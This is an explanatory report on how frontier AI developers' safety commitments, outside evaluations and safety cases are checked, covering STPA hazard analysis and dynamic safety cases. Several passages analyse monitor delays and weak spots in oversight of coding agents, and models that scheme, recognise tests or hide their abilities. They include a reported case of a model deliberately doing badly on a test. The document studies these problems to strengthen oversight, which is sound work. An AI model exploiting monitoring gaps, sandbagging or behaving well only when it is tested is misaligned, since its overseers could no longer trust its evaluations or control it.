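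*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces, with commentary, a public exchange from October 2026 between Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that version 3 dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also criticised Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California's law, which he said has no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, including strong biological safeguards, support for California's law and the delayed release of a model called Mythos.

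The case for revision is strongest where experience showed that a rule did not work. Testing every three months, for example, had taken time from better testing. A company that knows it will not keep a promise also does better to withdraw it openly than to break it in secret. But a commitment to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, which is also when the company is most likely to decide that the rule needs more flexibility. Amodei's list does not fully meet this objection, because past voluntary sacrifices do not commit a company to future ones it would rather not make.

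Small revisions to a safety policy can also add up, and comparing each version only with the previous one can hide the total change. Anthropic publishes a changelog that shows each revision. Comparing its current policy with the 2023 original takes more work but gives a better idea of how much the policy has changed. Developers could reduce suspicion about the timing of revisions by applying a weaker requirement only from the model after the one already in training.

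### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, the second of which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

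That finding is about the argument and leaves open whether the conclusion was true. METR made the same distinction in its October 2026 review of the next report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

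The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops applying as models become more capable, and Anthropic plans to make each new model more capable than the last. METR's agreement therefore covers the models of July 2026 and gives little reassurance about their successors, which will depend more heavily on the safeguards that METR found less convincing.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

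In November, METR published a second pair of documents after examining Anthropic's data much more closely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, Anthropic should have treated them as having crossed it under its own policy, and its assessment missed this.

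Outsiders cannot settle whether frontier developers have kept their written commitments as releases sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their work. METR was free to state its general conclusions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might have left room for disagreement.

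### Assessors with desks inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the access had begun, so it kept this written commitment within weeks.

Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з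 доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have more limited access.

OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in models, and Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine how models work. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

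| Assessor | What they can see | What they can publish | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Their findings, with redactions in set categories | No |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Whatever each agreement covers | Their findings, after redactions and possible delays | No announced power to do so |
| Quality department at QUMAS | The team's records, audited every sprint | Nothing; they report inside the company | Yes |
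| FDA, for a device that needs its permission | The application, and company records on inspection | A summary of the decision | Yes |

Anthropic likened its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The access is more comparable than the authority, because a bank cannot send its examiners home and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any power it has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Such ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

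Despite these weaknesses, an assessor who can only publish still has some influence. A finding that a company broke its framework could lead to a fine in California. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, so its public investors may also react to a critical report. But a warning works more slowly than a veto. An assessor who finds a missing safeguard on the morning of a release can only write about it, while QUMAS's quality department could keep the product off the market until somebody fixed it.

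Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block releases and internal use that present an unacceptable risk. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports this but expects disputes over individual decisions to be unavoidable because the science of assessing such risks is so immature.

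### A resignation and a delayed training run

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and described its culture as "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Robinson was unusually well placed to know how OpenAI gathers the evidence behind its system cards, so the criticism deserves more weight than most complaints from former employees. But "broken" describes a whole organisation and does not by itself identify a commitment that OpenAI failed to keep. OpenAI's reply also has some support, because the company had slowed Astra's development and paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. Both sides could be right if OpenAI follows its rules in the most visible cases and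 is less careful elsewhere.

Anthropic also slowed some of its training after a series of incidents in the summer. Adler told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a larger step, a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, it would be giving up about half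 its lead.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that improve its models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

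The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress with a computer model, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the delayed run will benefit from those improvements.

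Lifland's group expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted the wait as an experiment. A repeated wait has a larger effect than a single pause because it slows each generation of models that helps build the next. The group estimates that, if the wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Both estimates come from the same AI Futures model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

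Delaying dangerous capabilities was also only part of Anthropic's aim. If better security stops somebody from stealing the model's weights, the six weeks were worthwhile even if the model is just as dangerous when it arrives. It is less clear how anyone will know in January whether the work is complete. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". A medical device maker with an approved change plan would have had to define satisfactory progress in writing before starting the work.

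### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare the date of a model's release with the date of its safety report, or an old version of a policy with a new one. The late reports and the narrowed security standard are therefore easy to establish, and the remaining disagreement is about whether they mattered. These comparisons would not have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were not running on contractors' chats, or that OpenAI's own testers had doubts about GPT-4o. To learn whether a company kept its commitments about tests and safeguards, the public depends on the company, a former employee or an outside assessor with access.

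Other commitments are hard to check even with access. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature until companies make structured claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to do well on them. Even expert groups that have seen much of the same private evidence can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over the early-warning threshold.

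Counting known lapses is a poor way to compare developers. Anthropic appears in most of these cases partly because it reviews its own compliance and publishes a changelog, despite the bad press this brings. A developer that never looked for gaps would have none to report. The absence of a published lapse is evidence of compliance only when someone with access has looked for one and could have published what they found.

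Embedded assessors could make some commitments much easier to check if companies wrote them as yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the biological weapons classifiers run on all traffic last month, apart from listed exceptions?" or "Did anyone use the new model for capabilities research during its first 14 days?" METR could answer both without revealing anything that would help a competitor. No amount of access would let an assessor answer "Are the safeguards sufficient?" with a simple yes or no.

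## Can a model be argued safe when its uses and abilities are not known in advance?

Regulated industries use safety cases to argue that a product's safeguards are sufficient. Under the Ministry of Defence's definition, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted, the case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The maker of the infusion pump can specify that it will deliver painkillers in a hospital with a nurse nearby, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot specify the application or the environment.

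### A chain without its starting point

A trace chain starts from a hazard, and the pump's engineers could name theirs because they knew what the pump was for.

Suppose a programmer asks a general-purpose model for code that adds up a running total and stops a motor when the total reaches 10. A mistake in that code does no harm in a toy but can kill someone in a pump. The request and the answer may be identical in both cases, and the hazard arises in a product that the programmer builds later and the model's developer never sees.

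Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. Its abilities can change again with a new prompt, further training or a new tool. When a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may change the model without notice.

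*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists three assumptions behind traditional safety cases: the product is fairly stable, the evidence is fairly stable, and people manage every change. AI agents undermine all three because they can rewrite the product and select or summarise the evidence about it.

Engineers have proposed two ways to argue that a model is safe without a list of its hazards, and a company can use both. One is to start from outcomes that would be unacceptable in any use of the model. The other is to assume that any safety argument will go out of date and to plan its revision from the start.

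### What must never happen, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that the Stuttgart students used on their smart home, starts from unacceptable outcomes. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the need for it with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. When the legs unfolded, the sensors gave a false signal, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected such signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts would have missed the problem.

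The method has four steps:

1. List the losses, meaning the outcomes that the people concerned will not accept, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Turn each hazard round to get a constraint.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Take each command and ask whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time.
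4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about, including through false feedback or a command that nobody carries out.

The table applies the steps to the lander and to an AI coding agent. The coding agent example comes from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which analyses an agent that writes software inside the company that developed it.

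| Step | Mars Polar Lander | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Spacecraft destroyed | People lose control of the company's code and infrastructure |
| Hazard | Lander falls too fast near the ground | Safeguards do not match what the model can do |
| Constraint | Engines must run until touchdown | Safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times |
| Control structure | Software commands the engines; leg sensors report touchdown | Safety staff can stop the agent; monitors report what it does |
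| Dangerous command | Software shuts the engines down in mid-air | Safety staff stop the agent only after it has done harm |
| How it happens | Unfolding legs set off the sensors | The alert waits in a queue, or approval to stop takes too long |

The agent's constraint applies to any task, whether the agent is building a website or changing the code that trains the next model, so the analyst does not need to know the uses in advance.

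STPA requires the analyst to know the control structure. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over. Inside an AI company, an analyst can find out who can stop an agent and what those people see on their screens. Once the model has millions of customers, each customer has a different control structure, and the developer knows few of them. STPA therefore suits a model used in a known organisation much better than a model on general sale.

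The constraint is also less precise than "stop the motor before 10 mg". To check that safeguards match abilities, the company still has to measure the abilities, and those measurements have the same weaknesses as the tests behind capability thresholds.

### What analysts found when they applied STPA to AI

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company, so they reconstructed a typical one from safety frameworks, system cards, laws and other public documents. They assumed that it had reasonable safeguards, including monitors, restricted access and human review of code. They then applied STPA and two related methods.

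One of these methods checks whether a published plan is complete, and it found about 50 questionable items. The documents named someone who could widen an agent's use before an audit finished, but no one who could narrow it. They also described four duties, including incident reporting and the authority to pause, without saying who is responsible for them. The companies may well have people for these jobs, but outsiders cannot check.

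The STPA analysis highlighted delay. The public record describes monitoring that lags by about 30 minutes. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time, so a correct decision to stop it may come too late.

The other method looks for ways that ordinary work weakens safeguards even when nothing breaks. When a company replaces its model overnight, the monitors are still tuned to the old one. People gradually come to judge the agent's work by tests and documentation that it wrote earlier. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with its code tends to check whether the code fits the explanation, not whether the code is safe. Testing the model alone would miss these problems because they arise from how people work with it.

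*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) had earlier examined an agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. It described how a security team could detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because managers wanted the research finished and the team lacked the authority to overrule them. Mylius proposes that companies begin with an STPA pilot by one or two people. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that would probably have caused fewer major incidents, by at least four, had they been corrected early. That study concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it is better evidence of how much work STPA takes than of how useful it is for AI.

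Nobody has yet confirmed inside a company that the hazards on these lists occur. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank theirs, because estimating severity and likelihood requires operational data that companies keep private. They also expect that other analysts would produce a different list from the same documents. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, cover only a simple arrangement with one controller, not groups of agents or AI that changes its own training. They leave open whether their framework would work for AI far more capable than people.

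The method also needs some adjustment when a trained model gives the commands, because the model has no rule an analyst can read, like the lander's rule for shutting down its engines. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the method's steps for controllers that learn by trial and error.

### A safety case that expects to be revised

A team can organize a safety case around the results of an STPA. Mylius starts with the claim that the system is safe to deploy in a stated context and divides it into claims that each loss is prevented. Those claims depend on claims about hazards, then on claims about dangerous commands and their causes, and finally on evidence that particular safeguards work. If an incident disproves an assumption, the team can follow the links to the claims that depended on it.

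Without such links, revising a safety case takes a lot of work. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case requires many others. Standards require companies to keep the case up to date but give little advice on how. Denney and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. Lee and colleagues apply the idea to AI by connecting each claim to live measurements, so that a new test result updates the case.

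Put together, the proposals for a dynamic safety case come to four steps:

1. Divide the main claim into narrower ones, each of which could turn out to be false without the others.
2. Give each claim an indicator with a limit, as driverless-car developers do under UL 4600.
3. Decide in advance what will reopen a claim. This may be a reading beyond the limit, but also an incident, a new tool or a new version of the model.
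4. Let software collect the readings and mark the affected claims, and let people decide whether the argument still holds.

For the third step, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a technique by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy. The analyst searches the safety case for possible challenges, links each one to the claim it would call into question, and specifies what evidence would support the challenge. The paper's own method also recalculates confidence in a claim as evidence arrives, so confidence can fall gradually before the claim fails.

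### A new version breaks one claim

Suppose a company lets a coding agent change its software. The main claim of its safety case is that the agent cannot do lasting damage to that software or expose customer data. Every change goes live 40 minutes after the agent submits it. With version 1, the monitor raises an alert within 30 minutes, and a person needs another 5 minutes to block the change.

| Claim | Indicator and limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
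|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot open customer data | Customer databases open to its account: 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor recognises harmful actions | Planted harmful actions it flags: at least 95% | 97% | 96% |
| People can block a harmful change before it goes live | Time from action to block: under 40 min | 35 min | 55 min |
| Engineers can undo any change | Time to restore a backup in a drill: under 60 min | 25 min | 25 min |

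Version 2 is a better programmer and works three times as fast. Its logs are three times as long, so the monitor falls behind and alerts now take 50 minutes. The software marks the claim about blocking changes as broken, along with the main claim, which depends on all four of the others.

The company can keep the rest of its argument, but not all of the old evidence. Access to customer data depends on the account's settings, so an engineer only has to confirm that nobody has altered them. The monitor's 97 per cent result was for version 1, so the testers had to repeat the exercise with version 2. They also had to repeat the backup drill, since an agent that makes more changes could leave more to undo.

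The company could repair the broken claim by holding every change for 60 minutes. That would affect other parts of the safety case, because it would also delay urgent security fixes. Engineers would soon ask for an exemption, and exempted changes would go live before anyone could block them. Buying more computing power for the monitor would avoid these problems.

The figure of 96 per cent could be misleading, because the testers wrote their planted actions to resemble the mistakes of version 1. If version 2 goes wrong in new ways, the indicator will stay above its limit while the claim is false. Someone has to check whether each measurement still measures what the claim is about, and that is hard to automate.

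Few people have tried these methods in practice. Lee and colleagues illustrate theirs with an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, which is far less dangerous than a frontier model. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work beside people, finds that practical applications "remain scarce".

### The British sketches and the published cases

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI grew in 2024, though *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found "little clarity" on what they would look like. AISI started a research programme on them that year. It judged that too many scientific questions were open for anyone to write a full case yet for models much more advanced than those of the time, so it decided to write sketches, which set out what the argument and evidence would be if a particular safety method worked. Its partners included Apollo Research,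 GovAI and two frontier developers.

The results include a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of a safety argument for an agent that might be hostile but works under tight restrictions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses the harder claim that a model has the aims its developer intended. Its argument relies on debate, a method in which AI models help people to supervise other models. The researchers call the argument "not strong with current techniques", but writing it showed them what research was missing, and the sketch became the basis for part of the institute's research agenda.

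In 2024, AISI could say that existing models were incapable of the worst harms, so testing their abilities was enough. That argument is becoming harder to make. OpenAI has since treated GPT-6 Astra as having reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, so a safety case for Astra would have to rest on its safeguards.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case about scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Its main claim is that the "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside team's review of the logic in each branch of the argument. The reviewers objected that the main claim is too broad, because the argument supporting it covers only scheming and only one way of using the model inside the company. They recommended either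 narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm. Google DeepMind had identified some of the weaknesses itself.

A customer's safety case differs in scope from the model developer's. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work near people, and tried to build the robot maker's safety case on Google DeepMind's. They had to deal with the time between detecting a bad change and responding to it, growth in the model's abilities during the period the claim covers, and code already in robots that had been sold. Switching off the agent would not change the code in those robots. A developer could help by supplying a safety case for its model as a component, but Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers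 do not offer one.

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a regular safety case for models in use, although METR's reviews found gaps in their arguments.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A dynamic safety case can only detect problems with the claims it contains. If version 2 of the coding agent became good at persuading employees to give it their passwords, all four indicators might stay within their limits, because none of them measures persuasion.

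A safety case can also miss faults because of the losses it considers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of the work on frontier AI for considering only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A safety case limited to such losses would have included no claim about flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

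Supporters of STPA reply that the method has a fixed set of questions for every command, so a reviewer can at least see which ones the analysts skipped. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. They developed or teach the method, and the comparisons did not involve frontier models. STPA also lets stakeholders name any loss, including psychological harm, so analysts who list only catastrophes have chosen to do so.

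A developer can also make a separate claim that it searched for unlisted hazards, supported by evidence that skilled people looked hard and without a script. AISI notes that finding no hazards proves little unless there are good reasons to trust the searchers. The safety case would have to show that the testers were skilled, had enough time and had an incentive to find problems.

### When the model can recognise a test

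Suppose reviewers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is scheming. They give it a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes only 5 per cent of the time. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, a pass reduces the 20 per cent to about 1 per cent:

0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.012

Suppose that a scheming model recognises the test four times out of five and then behaves perfectly. It passes 81 per cent of the time, so a pass lowers the reviewers' estimate of the probability that the model is scheming only from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent. Repeating the test a hundred times would not help much if the model recognises it every time.

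One approach is to base the safety argument on what the model is able to do, not on what it intends. Google DeepMind's claim is of this kind, so it holds "even if" the model is misaligned. But a model can also hide its abilities, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to do badly on a test.

Evidence about safeguards is less affected by this problem. If human testers act as a hostile agent and try to get past the monitors, the result does not depend on the model's honesty, but it does depend on the testers being as inventive as the model, which becomes less likely with each new generation of models. Evidence that involves no model, such as the account settings in the example above, is the most robust, and a careful developer would base as much of the safety case on it as possible.

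### Arguments written to persuade

People who have to argue that a product is safe tend to look for reasons why it is. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has argued that safety cases would harm researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

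Feakins and colleagues agree that this is a danger, but they blame the way AI developers use the method. They argue that an aerospace engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that final tests confirm this. Much of the work on frontier AI begins after the model is finished, and the argument for its safety is that testers found nothing wrong. SINTEF's remedy for late safety cases, starting them on the first day of the project, would help here too.

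Language models make the problem worse, because they can produce a long and coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a release should first show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. The approver should also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. The researchers devised tests of this understanding but have not tried them on real decision-makers.

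Outside criticism is a stronger safeguard. Google DeepMind wrote the argument in its safety case as a tree of separate claims, so reviewers could point to the exact claim that went too far. In a long report, they would first have had to work out what the argument was. The order in which reviewers read may also matter. A reviewer who sees the developer's argument before the test results is in the same position as the engineer who reads an agent's explanation before its code. A company could give one reviewer only the evidence and ask what it supports.

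### Would a company write a case that could stop it?

Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, gives less than a 20 per cent chance that a frontier company will succeed in making a high-assurance safety case if it builds AI that outperforms the best human experts within four years. His standard is demanding, perhaps a total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime.

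His first reason is that the company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable governments, which he thinks no company can do in time. His second is the risk of scheming. Even if all the evidence looked good, which he considers unlikely, he would still put the chance of scheming at around 3 per cent. Reaching 0.25 per cent would take further evidence strong enough to cut the risk more than tenfold. Tight restrictions on the model might provide some of that evidence, but he sees perhaps a 40 per cent chance that achieving even a tenfold reduction would be too burdensome.

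Greenblatt also doubts that a company would stop if it could not make the case. If it paused for several years, it would no longer be among the leaders, and a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can tell itself that the world is safer if it continues. He accepts that reasoning in many circumstances. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to turn several of its strictest commitments into recommendations for the whole industry fits his forecast fairly well.

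Mylius answers that a hazard analysis is useful even to a company that never reaches high assurance, because it gives decision-makers a more accurate picture of the risk. Greenblatt partly agrees, since he thinks a company can reasonably use safety cases to direct its own safety work. But he expects them to have little effect on whether the company releases a model, and he prefers research that could produce clear evidence of danger. The two aims are compatible if a company publishes the claims that failed along with those that held, including, for the coding agent, the 55 minutes, which would be the most informative number in the file.

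His forecast assumes that governments do not force all the leading companies to meet the same standard. Such a requirement would remove the competitive reason for going ahead without a safety case. He also says a company could bind itself without a law by explaining publicly when it would pause and what the safety case must show before it resumes, and by asking its employees to hold it to that.
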